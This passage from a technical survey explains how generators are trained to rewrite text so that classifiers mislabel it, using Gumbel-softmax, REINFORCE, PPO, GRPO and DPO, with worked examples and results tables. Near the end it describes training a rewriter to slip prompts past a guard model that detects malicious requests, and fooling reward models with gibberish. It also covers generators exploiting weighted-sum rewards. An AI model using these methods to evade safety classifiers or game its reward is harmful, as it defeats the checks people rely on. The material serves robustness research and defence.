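$$s_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

- $p_i$ is the generator's probability for word $i$, and $V$ is the number of words in its vocabulary.
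- $g_i$ is the random Gumbel number for word $i$.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that the engineer chooses.
- $s_i$ is the share of word $i$ in the blend. The shares sum to 1.

If the random numbers for "great", "fine" and "decent" are 0.2, 1.3 and 0.4, the sums are −0.31, 0.10 and −1.90, and the Gumbel-max trick picks "fine". Gumbel-softmax produces one of these blends instead:

| Temperature | "great" | "fine" | "decent" |
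|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

A classifier normally handles a word by looking up its row in an embedding matrix $E$, which has one row per word. Looking up "fine" gives the same result as multiplying $E$ by a list with a 1 for "fine" and a 0 for every other word. The blend $s$ can replace that list. If the embeddings of the three words are (1.0, 0.2), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8), the classifier receives their weighted average, about (0.61, 0.47) at temperature 1. Every step from the generator's weights to this average is differentiable, so the gradient indicates how the generator should shift the probability of each word at each position.

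No word has the embedding (0.61, 0.47), and the classifier was never trained on such a vector. The generator may therefore learn blends that fool the classifier although none of the words in them would, but in a real attack it has to write words. A lower temperature reduces this mismatch by bringing the blend closer to one word, but it makes the gradient erratic because the smooth function becomes almost a step. Most draws then give nearly no gradient, and the few in which two words almost tie give a very large one. Huijben and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias, an error that persists on average, and variance, an error that differs from draw to draw.

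A common compromise is to lower the temperature during training. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato lowered it from 5 to 1 over the first 10,000 of 20,000 updates. They tested this only on short arithmetic strings such as "x+x-x/x", and many of their generator's strings still broke the grammar. Another compromise is the straight-through variant, which gives the classifier the real word but computes the gradient as if it had received the blend, so the gradient is still biased.

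### Matching two vocabularies

Multiplying the blend by $E$ makes sense only if the generator and the classifier have the same vocabulary, with the tokens in the same order, which is usually not true of models from different families. The grey-box sentiment framework of Xu, Zhong and colleagues uses one vocabulary for both models, and GenerAT, an adversarial training method, also shares the embeddings between them. Both solutions restrict which models an engineer can combine.

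Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *XVD*, translate between vocabularies instead. XVD stands for "cross-vocabulary differentiable". Their generator is a paraphraser built on T5, a language model from Google, with a vocabulary of 32,100 tokens. The classifiers are two relatives of BERT with vocabularies of 30,522. The classifier receives

$$W = P\,M\,E$$

where $P$ has one row per position in the text and holds the generator's blend for that position, $E$ is the classifier's embedding matrix, and $M$ is a table with 32,100 rows and 30,522 columns that maps each generator token to one or more classifier tokens. About 11,000 generator tokens have an exact counterpart, so their rows contain a single 1. The classifier's tokenizer splits most of the remaining 22,000 or so into pieces, and the pieces get equal weight. If it splits "unlikable" into two pieces, each gets 0.5. This loses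 some information, because the classifier would normally read the two pieces one after the other and now receives their average in a single position.

Roth and colleagues updated only the generator during training. Its objective rewarded a drop in the classifier's confidence, similarity, and entailment (whether the original implies the rewrite). It penalized diverging from the reference model and producing outputs that resembled one another. They attacked two classifiers, ELECTRA and DistilBERT, on six datasets of short texts. The table gives the percentage of texts for which the attack flipped the label and met minimum scores for similarity, fluency and entailment. XVD's figures are averages over three random seeds.

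| Dataset | XVD against ELECTRA | BERT-Attack against ELECTRA | XVD against DistilBERT | BERT-Attack against DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 46 | 37 | 59 | 38 |
| Question types | 58 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| Subjectivity | 63 | 46 | 14 | 40 |
| Film reviews | 30 | 47 | 28 | 46 |
| Financial news | 72 | 32 | 25 | 43 |
| Emotion | 64 | 66 | 87 | 67 |

XVD did better than BERT-Attack in seven of the twelve comparisons. The measure may favour XVD slightly, because it includes an entailment score and XVD trains on one. XVD's results also had standard deviations of up to 15 points between seeds. On the subjectivity dataset, XVD flipped DistilBERT's label on 98% of texts but passed the quality checks on only 14%, so the generator mostly learned to fool the classifier with poor text.

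The rewrites that pass are freer than word substitutions. XVD turned the question "What is the atomic weight of silver?" into "Tell me the atomic weight of silver?", and the classifier no longer labelled it as a request for a number. For the same question, BERT-Attack changed "weight" to "composition", which arguably changes the correct label too.

Roth and colleagues tried to measure how much the mapping weakens the attack by attacking a T5 classifier, which needs no mapping. XVD succeeded on 44% of financial news texts against T5, which they compare with 39% against ELECTRA and 28% against DistilBERT. But their main results give 72% for ELECTRA on the same dataset, so the comparison doesn't show whether the mapping weakens the attack. They also note that T5 may be easier to attack because the generator is a T5 model.

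### Learning from a score

Policy gradients leave the text as real words. The generator writes a whole rewrite, the classifier labels it, and the result becomes a single number, the reward. Let the reward $r(x')$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, for a task with two labels. The generator should maximise its average reward over all the rewrites $x'$ it might write for a review $x$:

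$$J(\phi) = \sum_{x'} p_\phi(x'\mid x)\, r(x')$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the generator's weights. They affect only the probabilities and not the rewards, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_{x'} r(x')\,\nabla_\phi\, p_\phi(x'\mid x) = \sum_{x'} p_\phi(x'\mid x)\, r(x')\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x'\mid x)$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. The result is an average over the generator's own rewrites, which the engineer can estimate by sampling a few. For each sampled rewrite, the update moves the weights in the direction that makes that rewrite more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward. Ronald Williams published this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, which the generator already computes. The classifier does not need to be differentiable, because it supplies only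 a number.

In this form the method learns slowly. Rewards between 0 and 1 are never negative, so each update makes the sampled rewrite more probable even if it barely affected the classifier. The generator improves only because good rewrites get larger pushes than bad ones over many samples. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ and use $r(x') - b$. On average this leaves the gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

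$$\sum_{x'} p_\phi(x'\mid x)\; b\; \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x'\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\phi \sum_{x'} p_\phi(x'\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\phi 1 = 0$$

The argument requires that $b$ doesn't depend on which rewrite the generator happened to draw.

Suppose the generator can produce only three rewrites of a review, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 set by three adjustable numbers called logits. If the rewrites earn rewards of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, the average reward is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.34. The gradient of the average reward with respect to each logit is that rewrite's probability times the difference between its reward and the average.

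| Rewrite | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Gradient for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.36 | +0.108 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.06 | +0.012 |

B is the only rewrite that flips the label, since its reward is above 0.5. C's reward is just below 0.5, but its gradient is still slightly positive. Adding these gradients to the logits changes the probabilities to 0.45, 0.34 and 0.21 and raises the average reward to 0.37.

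A real generator has too many possible rewrites to list, so each update relies on a few samples. With one sample and no baseline, the variance of the estimated gradient, summed over the three logits, is 0.122. Using the average reward as the baseline reduces it to 0.016. The remaining noise is larger for longer texts, because every word in a successful rewrite gets the same credit, including words that didn't help fool the classifier.

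### Early generators and their baselines

In early attempts, results depended heavily on the baseline and the generator's starting point. In *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, Wong (2017) trained a small generator to rewrite spam so that a simple spam filter would accept it. The reward was a weighted sum of the filter's probability for "not spam" and the rewrite's similarity to the original, as measured by a separate network. Wong used a running average of past rewards as the baseline.

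Wong printed examples from the main experiment in which the filter began by recognising spam. In these, the filter's probability for "not spam" rose but stayed far below 0.5, going from 0.00008 to 0.002 for one message. The generator later learned to get a large reward by stringing together words typical of Enron's office email, such as "agenda" and "bids", that were unrelated to the original message. In every run, its output turned into repetitive text within one to four passes through the data.

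Wong suspected that rewards were too sparse, and the printed examples support this. One rewrite raised the probability of "not spam" about tenfold, from 0.00005 to 0.0005, but that added less than 0.0005 to the reward, which a slight change in the similarity score could outweigh. Training on the 171 spam messages that were hardest for the filter to classify gave better examples, including one with a "not spam" probability of 0.984. But that rewrite contained the phrase "president - president president ceo", and the generator still collapsed.

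In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) first trained their generator on five million pairs of texts that included paraphrases and deliberate misspellings. The generator could therefore write plausible variants before it received any reward. The reward was one minus the classifier's probability for the correct label, plus 0.5 times a score for similar meaning and 0.25 times a score for similar spelling.

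They used self-critical training. For each review, the generator samples one rewrite and also writes a greedy one, choosing the most probable word at each position. The greedy rewrite's reward is the baseline, so a sample becomes more probable only if its reward is higher than that. In the three-rewrite example, the greedy rewrite is A, with a reward of 0.1, so drawing B gives a difference of 0.6, drawing C gives 0.3 and drawing A gives no update. The variance is 0.076, which is lower than with no baseline but higher than with the true average. However, this baseline needs only one extra rewrite and one extra query.

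Vijayaraghavan and Roy's generator cut the accuracy of an IMDB classifier from 89.95% to 18.5%. The same generator without reinforcement learning cut it only to about 56%, so the classifier's feedback accounts for much of the effect. However, the classifier was an older kind of network that is easier to fool than BERT. Vijayaraghavan and Roy showed each of 100 successful attacks to three people, and 94.6% of the answers agreed with the original label, which is good evidence that the attacks mostly preserved sentiment.

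Neither project retrained the classifier, but *LexicalAT* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) trains the generator and classifier in alternation. For each word in a text, the generator picks one of five actions: keep the word, or replace it with a synonym, a broader term, a narrower term or a "neighbour" that shares the same broader term, such as "wolf" for "fox". WordNet, a lexical database, then supplies the replacement. The database lookup has no gradient, but the generator can still be trained with a policy gradient, which needs only the probability of each action. The reward is the fall in the logarithm of the classifier's probability for the correct label, minus the average fall.

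Clean accuracy rose slightly. On the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, a BERT classifier went from 92.60% to 93.03%, or about eight more correct answers out of 1,821. On another set of reviews, the gain was about one answer out of 1,089. Robust accuracy rose more. On attacked sentences from the Treebank, a smaller recurrent network went from 69.9% to 76.4%. These attacks came from LexicalAT's own generators, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would do against a new generator.

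A running average, like Wong's, also works poorly when some reviews are much easier to attack than others. Suppose rewrites of one review earn an average reward of 0.8 and rewrites of another earn 0.1, so the overall average is 0.45. A reward of 0.7 on the easy review then counts as a success even though it is below that review's average, and a reward of 0.3 on the hard one counts as a failure even though it is unusually good for that review. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by giving each text its own baseline. At regular intervals, a T5 paraphraser generates 48 rewrites of each training text, and their average reward becomes that text's baseline until the next round.

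### PPO and GRPO

A baseline reduces noise, but one unlucky batch can still change the generator so much that it stops writing sensible text. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how much each batch can change it. The generator writes a batch of rewrites and then makes several updates on them, maximising

$$\min\big(\rho\,\mathrm{adv},\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\mathrm{adv}\big)$$

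where $\rho$ is the rewrite's current probability divided by its probability when the generator wrote it, $\mathrm{adv}$ is its advantage (the reward minus a baseline), and "clip" keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, rewrite B has a positive advantage, so raising its probability from 0.3 improves the objective until it reaches 0.36. Beyond that there is nothing more to gain from this batch. Rewrite A has a negative advantage, and the incentive to lower its probability ends at 0.4. In language models, PPO usually applies this rule word by word, and a second network, the critic, estimates the baseline at each position. The critic can take as much memory as the generator.

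Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, used a form of PPO to train a paraphraser against five classifiers related to BERT. Half of the reward was based on one minus the classifier's probability for the correct label, and half on a score for whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. They removed rewrites with low implication scores, added the rest to the training data and retrained each classifier from scratch.

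Clean accuracy rose in 19 of 23 combinations of classifier and dataset, but plain paraphrasing may explain much of this rise. In 12 combinations, Kassem and Saad also trained the classifier on rewrites from the paraphraser as it was before it learned from the classifier. Accuracy was lower than with the PPO version in nine of these and higher in three, and the median difference was only about 0.3 points.

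Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but removes the critic. The generator writes a group of rewrites of the same text, and each rewrite's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains A, B and C once each, the average is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.245, and the advantages are −1.22, +1.22 and 0. C no longer gets a push upwards because its reward equals the group's average, which is higher than the true average of 0.34.

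Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0.01, 0.07 and 0.04 exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4. This helps the generator learn when a confident classifier makes all rewards tiny, and might have helped with Wong's spam filter, but it also magnifies differences that are only noise. The generator still learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, as in Tava's runs.

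### Keeping the rewrites that work

In filtered fine-tuning, the generator produces many rewrites of each text. The engineer keeps those that fool the classifier and pass the label and fluency checks, then trains the generator to reproduce them. The engineer can repeat the process with the improved generator. This method needs no reinforcement learning software.

Fine-tuning on only the kept rewrites is closely related to REINFORCE. If the reward is 1 for every rewrite the engineer keeps and 0 for the others, and there is no baseline, the REINFORCE update on a batch is the same as one step of ordinary fine-tuning on the kept rewrites. The simplification loses information. In the three-rewrite example, only B survives the filter, so the generator learns nothing from C, although C brought the classifier close to a mistake. The update also never lowers A's probability directly, which falls only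 as B becomes more probable.

The chance of finding a successful attack on a text depends heavily on how many rewrites the generator samples. If 30% of rewrites fool the classifier, eight attempts yield at least one success on 94% of texts. If 1% do, eight attempts succeed on only 8% of texts, and 100 attempts on 63%. Easy texts therefore fill most of the training set, and the generator mainly learns to repeat attacks on the classifier's weakest points. An engineer can limit this by keeping at most one or two rewrites of each text.

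Preference pairs also make use of the failures. For a rewrite $x'_w$ that fooled the classifier and a rewrite $x'_l$ of the same text that didn't, DPO, the method that trained DuoGuard's generator, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{p_\phi(x'_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x'_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\phi(x'_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x'_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. At the start the generator equals the reference model, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose B is the preferred rewrite and A the other one, and training moves B from 0.3 to 0.45 and A from 0.5 to 0.35. The bracket becomes 0.76. With $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.38, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it falls only to 0.66, so the generator has reason to move much further from the reference model.

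DPO ignores how far apart the classifier's scores for the two rewrites are. A pair in which the classifier made a very large error counts as much as one in which the two rewrites fell just on either side of the decision boundary. In co-training, the engineer also has to collect new pairs after each classifier update.

### Comparing the training signals

| | Gumbel-softmax | Policy gradient | Filtered fine-tuning or preference pairs |
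|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the classifier | Weights, gradients and vocabulary | A score for each text | A predicted label for each text |
| Information from one rewrite | A gradient for every word | One number | Success or failure |
| Main source of error | Bias, because blends are not words | Variance between samples | Too few successes on hard texts |
| Main use of compute | Backpropagation through the classifier | New rewrites for every update | Rewrites that the filter discards |
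| Edits | Words that the generator writes itself | Any edit, including database lookups | Any edit, including database lookups |

A policy gradient can also work with predicted labels alone, if the reward is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

A defender has the access to the classifier that Gumbel-softmax needs, but the method may take too much memory or be too inflexible. XVD's blend for a 32-token text contains about a million numbers, and every extra model that scores the text needs its own mapping and gradient. A dictionary filter, spelling checker or human rater provides no gradient, but can easily contribute to a reward or reject a rewrite. A policy gradient also works when the classifier is a general-purpose language model available only as an online service, although the number of queries may make training expensive.

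No result here shows which signal trains the better attacker. Roth and colleagues trained T5 paraphrasers with Gumbel-softmax in one project and REINFORCE in another. Both projects included film reviews and financial news, but they used different quality thresholds, so their success rates are not comparable.

Besides DuoGuard, two recent projects train their attackers on real text instead of blends. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) trains a language model to rewrite prompts so that they get past a guard model, a classifier that detects malicious requests. When the guard's label is wrong, the rewriter's reward is one minus the guard's probability for the correct label; otherwise it is zero. Training with PPO raised the attack success rate by about 6% over prompting alone, and the paper names GRPO as a next step. *RL-ATTACK*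 (2026) uses reinforcement learning in a black-box attack on language models. It criticises TextFooler and BERT-Attack for taking substitute words from outside sources that are not optimised for the model under attack.

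## What the generator is rewarded for

Whichever training signal carries the classifier's errors, the engineer still has to choose the generator objective, the quantity that the generator learns to increase. The simplest choice is the classifier's loss on the rewrite $x'$:

$$R_{\text{error}} = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x')$$

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x')$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the original label $y$. The formula uses only the label of the original review, not its text. For a positive review, "This film is awful" therefore earns a high reward, and so does a string of random words that the classifier calls negative. Neither is an adversarial example, because no careful reader would call either text positive. Engineers add terms to the reward to rule out such shortcuts, though the generator can exploit each of these terms too.

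### What the bare objective produces

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used a bare score of this kind to train a language model to attack reward models, which are networks that grade a chat model's answers so that engineers can train it on the grades. A fixed table replaced the tokens the attacker wrote with other tokens, the reward model graded the resulting gibberish, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring outputs more likely. Against a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark, two such tables led to average scores of 33.64 and 43.78, compared with 17.48 for reference answers from GPT-5. The result shows that a strong scorer can rate nonsense far above good text, and that training on the score alone can find such nonsense. It doesn't show that every generator would drift into gibberish, because the token replacement deliberately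 pushes the search out of natural language.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares several ways of swapping words to fool a model. Swaps that follow the gradient tend to produce nonsense, while swaps suggested by a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context, produce much more readable text that still fools the target. A generator rewarded only for fooling the target gets no extra reward for readable text.

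A generator may also attack only one class. When Xu and colleagues trained a generator on Yelp reviews, the classifier's accuracy fell to 28.4% on rewritten negative reviews but stayed at 99.8% on positive ones. They suspect that writing positive words into every review is easier than learning to attack both classes. The two terms in their objective for keeping rewrites close to the original did not prevent this.

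### Similarity to the original

A similarity term rewards rewrites that keep the original's meaning. The usual version compares embeddings:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \cos\big(e(x),\, e(x')\big)$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of the text $x$. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, give examples with and without this term. They trained mT5, a multilingual relative of T5, to attack sentiment classifiers in up to five languages. With the term, the generator turned "I love that it keeps the wine cold" into "In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold!" Without it, the rewrite began "The wine is delicious" and left out the temperature. The classifier labelled both rewrites negative. Another term keeps the rewrite in the original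 language. Without it, a German review became "Solch ein ayuda!", which ends in the Spanish word for "help".

Cosine similarity is a crude measure of meaning. Many embeddings place "cheap" and "pricey" close together, because the two words occur in similar contexts. Kassem and Saad point out that BERTScore, a measure based on contextual embeddings, rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as highly similar. Their paraphraser's reward uses mutual implication instead:

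$$\mathrm{MI}(x,x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p(x \Rightarrow x') + p(x' \Rightarrow x)\,\big]$$

For each term, a language model trained on such judgements estimates the probability that one text implies the other. Checking both directions catches missing information. "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" implies "The acting is superb", but not the reverse. If the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.04, the score is 0.51. Kassem and Saad discard rewrites that score below 0.5 before retraining the classifier, so this rewrite would still pass. A separate minimum for each direction would be stricter.

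### Fluency and distance from the starting model

If $e(x)$ is just the average of the word embeddings, it ignores word order, and a shuffled sentence gets a perfect similarity score. A fluency term penalises such text by using a language model to estimate how predictable it is:

$$R_{\text{flu}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{LM}}(x'_t \mid x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $x'_t$ is the token at position $t$. Dividing by $T$ keeps the term from favouring short texts merely because they have fewer tokens to predict. This term ignores the original, so "The film is good" is an equally fluent rewrite of any review.

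A KL penalty compares the generator with its frozen starting copy, the reference model, on the same original:

$$K = \log p_\phi(x'\mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x'\mid x)$$

The average of $K$ over the generator's rewrites is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in DuoGuard's objective. If training raises a rewrite's probability from 0.01 to 0.20, $K$ is ln 20, or 3.0, and with a weight of 0.2 the penalty is 0.6. Because the reference model is a paraphraser, it gives a low probability both to broken sentences and to fluent sentences about something else. The penalty therefore partly duplicates the fluency and similarity terms.

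How much the penalty restrains the generator depends on the scale of the reward. Kassem and Saad use a weight of 0.2 with a reward of at most 1, and their formula sums the penalty over the tokens. The penalty cancels a full reward once a rewrite is $e^5$, or about 150, times as probable as at the start. In the constraint-enforcing reward, Roth and colleagues use a weight of 0.4, but the reward can reach 10 and they divide the penalty by the number of tokens. The penalty would cancel a full reward only if each token became, on average, $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times as probable. A penalty this weak mainly affects the choice between rewrites that earn similar rewards.

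### Class balance and diversity

Xu and colleagues' remedy for one-sided attacks is to train on whichever class the generator attacks least successfully. For each label $c$, let $A_c$ be the average of $\log p_\theta(c\mid x')$ over the batch's rewrites of texts with that label. The generator minimises

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \max_c A_c$$

Suppose $A_c$ is −0.01 for positive reviews and −1.60 for negative ones. The average is about −0.81, and the generator can keep lowering it by attacking negative reviews harder. If the generator has to lower the maximum instead, which is −0.01, its next update works only on positive reviews. With the maximum in place of the average, the classifier's accuracy was 72.3% on positive reviews and 78.8% on negative ones.

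A diversity term discourages the generator from repeating one attack. The constraint-enforcing reward has no such term, and Roth and colleagues found that successful rewrites often shared the same phrases. Their multilingual attack includes a penalty for this. For a batch of $n$ originals and their rewrites, the penalty is

$$d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\cos\big(e(x'_i),e(x'_j)\big) - \cos\big(e(x_i),e(x_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

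If two unrelated reviews have a cosine of 0.1 and a shared opening raises their rewrites' cosine to 0.7, that pair adds 0.36 to the penalty. The penalty compares rewrites of different originals, so it doesn't encourage the generator to write several different attacks on one review. The penalty's weight was 0.1 for product reviews and 10 for tweets.

### A cap on the classifier's error

The bare objective has no upper limit. Lowering the correct label's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the reward, as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.01, even though the classifier was already wrong at 0.01. The extra reward may also encourage the generator to write text that doesn't match its label, since an easy way to make a classifier almost certain that a review is negative is to write a negative review.

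Xu and colleagues noticed that their generator tended to produce rewrites that the classifier labelled wrongly with high confidence. They responded with label smoothing, which gives the generator a milder target. Instead of a probability of 1 for the wrong label, it aims for 0.6. If $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, the corresponding loss is

$$L_{\text{cap}} = -0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

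The loss reaches its minimum of 0.67 at $q = 0.6$. It rises to 1.85 at $q = 0.99$, higher than the 1.42 at $q = 0.10$, where the classifier is still confident and correct. The loss therefore rewards the generator for stopping just past the decision boundary, where a rewrite is more likely to keep the original meaning.

Rewarding the fall in probability instead of the fall in log probability also limits the reward. *RL-ATTACK* does this by default. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7, and any further fall can add at most 0.2. The paper also describes two variants. One passes the fall through a sigmoid function, and the other multiplies it by the original confidence, which gives less weight to texts that the classifier was already unsure about.

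The multilingual attack drops the error term from the objective once the correct label's probability has fallen by a set amount, which is 0.5 for a task with two labels. With backpropagation, the dropped term contributes no gradient, so the generator is then trained only on the other terms. The rule wouldn't suit a policy gradient, because dropping the term would suddenly lower the reward and steer the generator away from its best attacks.

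### The grey-box framework

Xu and colleagues combined several of these terms in a system that trains a generator and hardens a classifier. The generator starts as an autoencoder, a model that has learned to reproduce its input. A paraphraser trained on other text had performed poorly on Yelp reviews. In an attack step, the generator minimises

$$L = \lambda_1\big(\lambda_2 L_{\text{rec}} + (1-\lambda_2)L_{\text{sem}}\big) + (1-\lambda_1)L_{\text{adv}}$$

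- $L_{\text{adv}} = \log p_\theta(y\mid x')$ falls as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct label.
- $L_{\text{rec}} = -\log p_\phi(x\mid x)$ is the reconstruction loss, which is low if the generator is likely to reproduce the original word for word.
- $L_{\text{sem}}$ is the cosine similarity between the average word embeddings of the original and the rewrite.
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights between 0 and 1.

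The similarity term in this formula has the wrong sign. Minimising a cosine pushes the two texts apart, but Xu and colleagues write that the term promotes similarity, so a minus sign is presumably missing. Replacing the cosine with $1 - \cos$ corrects the loss. The formula for the multilingual attack has a similar sign error. Its language term is a loss that measures the drop in confidence that the rewrite is in the original language, yet the formula adds it to an objective that the generator maximises. The rule for ending training subtracts this loss, which must be the intention.

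Two more techniques change the generator itself. Counter-fitted embeddings are word vectors adjusted with a dictionary so that synonyms move together and antonyms move apart. The copy mechanism lets the generator rewrite only the words that most affect a sentiment classifier's output, usually strong ones such as "awesome" or "bad", and copy the rest.

Xu and colleagues tested these additions against an LSTM, an older kind of network, which had 96.8% accuracy on unaltered test reviews. They tuned most versions to reduce the LSTM's accuracy to between 70% and 80%, so that text quality could be compared across versions. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the rewrite shares with the original. Two annotators judged a small sample, and the last three columns give the shares for which they found the original sentiment, could not tell, or found a different sentiment.

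| Generator | Accuracy, positive | Accuracy, negative | BLEU | Same sentiment | Cannot tell | Different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.8% | 28.4% | 55.3 | – | – | – |
| Class balance | 72.3% | 78.8% | 65.9 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Label smoothing | 77.8% | 70.4% | 80.3 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Smoothing, counter-fitting | 66.5% | 86.7% | 79.9 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Smoothing, counter-fitting, copying | 70.9% | 83.8% | 85.7 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

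Balancing the classes fixed the one-sided attack, but annotators still mostly couldn't interpret the text. Reversed sentiment was much rarer than unclear sentiment in every version. Label smoothing made the largest difference, and it also evened out the two classes without the balance term. This is probably because $L_{\text{adv}}$ has no lower limit, so the plain generator could make up for ignoring positive reviews by making the classifier extremely wrong on negative ones. Label smoothing adds a limit, so the generator has to attack both classes. Adding the balance term to the later versions helped little.

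Even the best version of the generator did not write better text than TextFooler, which searches for word substitutions. The generator's rewrites of the test set lowered the LSTM's accuracy to 77.1% and had a BLEU of 83.5, while TextFooler's lowered it to 73.6% and had a BLEU of 88.5. Paid annotators also found TextFooler's rewrites more natural and closer in meaning, but they recognised the original sentiment more often in the generator's rewrites.

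### The grey-box defence

For defence, the framework uses two copies of the classifier, which start with the same weights. One stays frozen, and the generator learns to fool it in the attack steps. The other trains in the defence steps, where the loss is

$$L_{\text{def}} = -\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x) - \log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x')$$

with $\theta^*$ for the weights of the copy that learns. Training takes two defence steps for every attack step.

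Defence steps also update the generator. The gradient of $L_{\text{def}}$ flows back through the rewrite, so the generator learns to write text that the hardened copy labels correctly. This partly undoes the attack step, but it may help preserve labels. If the rewrite of a positive text has become clearly negative, it is hard to classify as positive, so the defence loss discourages it. The results don't separate these effects. The attack steps target only the frozen copy, so this is not full co-training.

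Xu and colleagues compared the hardened LSTM with versions trained on examples from TextFooler and from HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement words. They left out copying for this experiment because the defence worked better without it in preliminary tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent. TYC is another gradient-based attack.

| Classifier | No attack | TYC | HotFlip | TextFooler | Grey-box generator |
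|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Trained on HotFlip | 96.6 | 69.5 | 61.2 | 66.4 | 83.2 |
| Trained on TextFooler | 96.9 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 74.5 | 86.3 |
| Grey-box training | 97.2 | 76.0 | 97.1 | 76.5 | 90.0 |

Grey-box training gave the best accuracy in every column and did not reduce clean accuracy. But it improved on the original classifier by only 0.7 points against TYC and 2.9 against TextFooler. The large gains were against HotFlip and the kind of generator used in training, so the robustness was not general. The attacks were also mild, since Xu and colleagues had tuned them to leave the original classifier with roughly 75% accuracy.

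Training on HotFlip examples made the classifier worse against three of the four attacks, including HotFlip itself. Xu and colleagues suspect that the poor quality of these examples added noise. If so, a defender needs the similarity and fluency terms as much as an attacker does.

### How a generator exploits a weighted sum

Xu and colleagues' loss is a weighted sum, as are the rewards in *RL-ATTACK* and in Kassem and Saad's method, which they call TPRL. In a weighted sum, a high score on one term can compensate for a very low score on another. TPRL's reward before the KL penalty is

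$$r = 0.5\,\big(1 - p_\theta(y\mid x')\big) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MI}(x,x')$$

The table applies this formula to four made-up rewrites. The last column uses a stricter rule, under which the reward is $1 - p_\theta(y\mid x')$ if mutual implication is at least 0.5 and zero otherwise.

| Rewrite | Probability of correct label | Mutual implication | Weighted sum | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
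| Nonsense | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Paraphrase that lowers confidence | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Adversarial example | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The adversarial example earns the most under both rules, but an untrained generator may rarely write one. Under the weighted sum, copying the review or writing nonsense earns almost as much as the paraphrase, though only the paraphrase is a step towards a successful attack. Training can easily settle on either shortcut. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because if the error term has weight $w$, nonsense earns about $w$ and copying about $1-w$, so one of them always earns at least half of the maximum.

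TPRL has several safeguards against these shortcuts. The generator starts as a good paraphraser, and the KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. A separate tool also picks the best of ten candidates for adequacy and fluency, and Kassem and Saad compute the reward on that one. They still list the single combined reward as a limitation and suggest methods that optimise the two aims separately. In one experiment, with BERT-base on hate speech, the generator never learned an effective attack and its rewards stayed very low.

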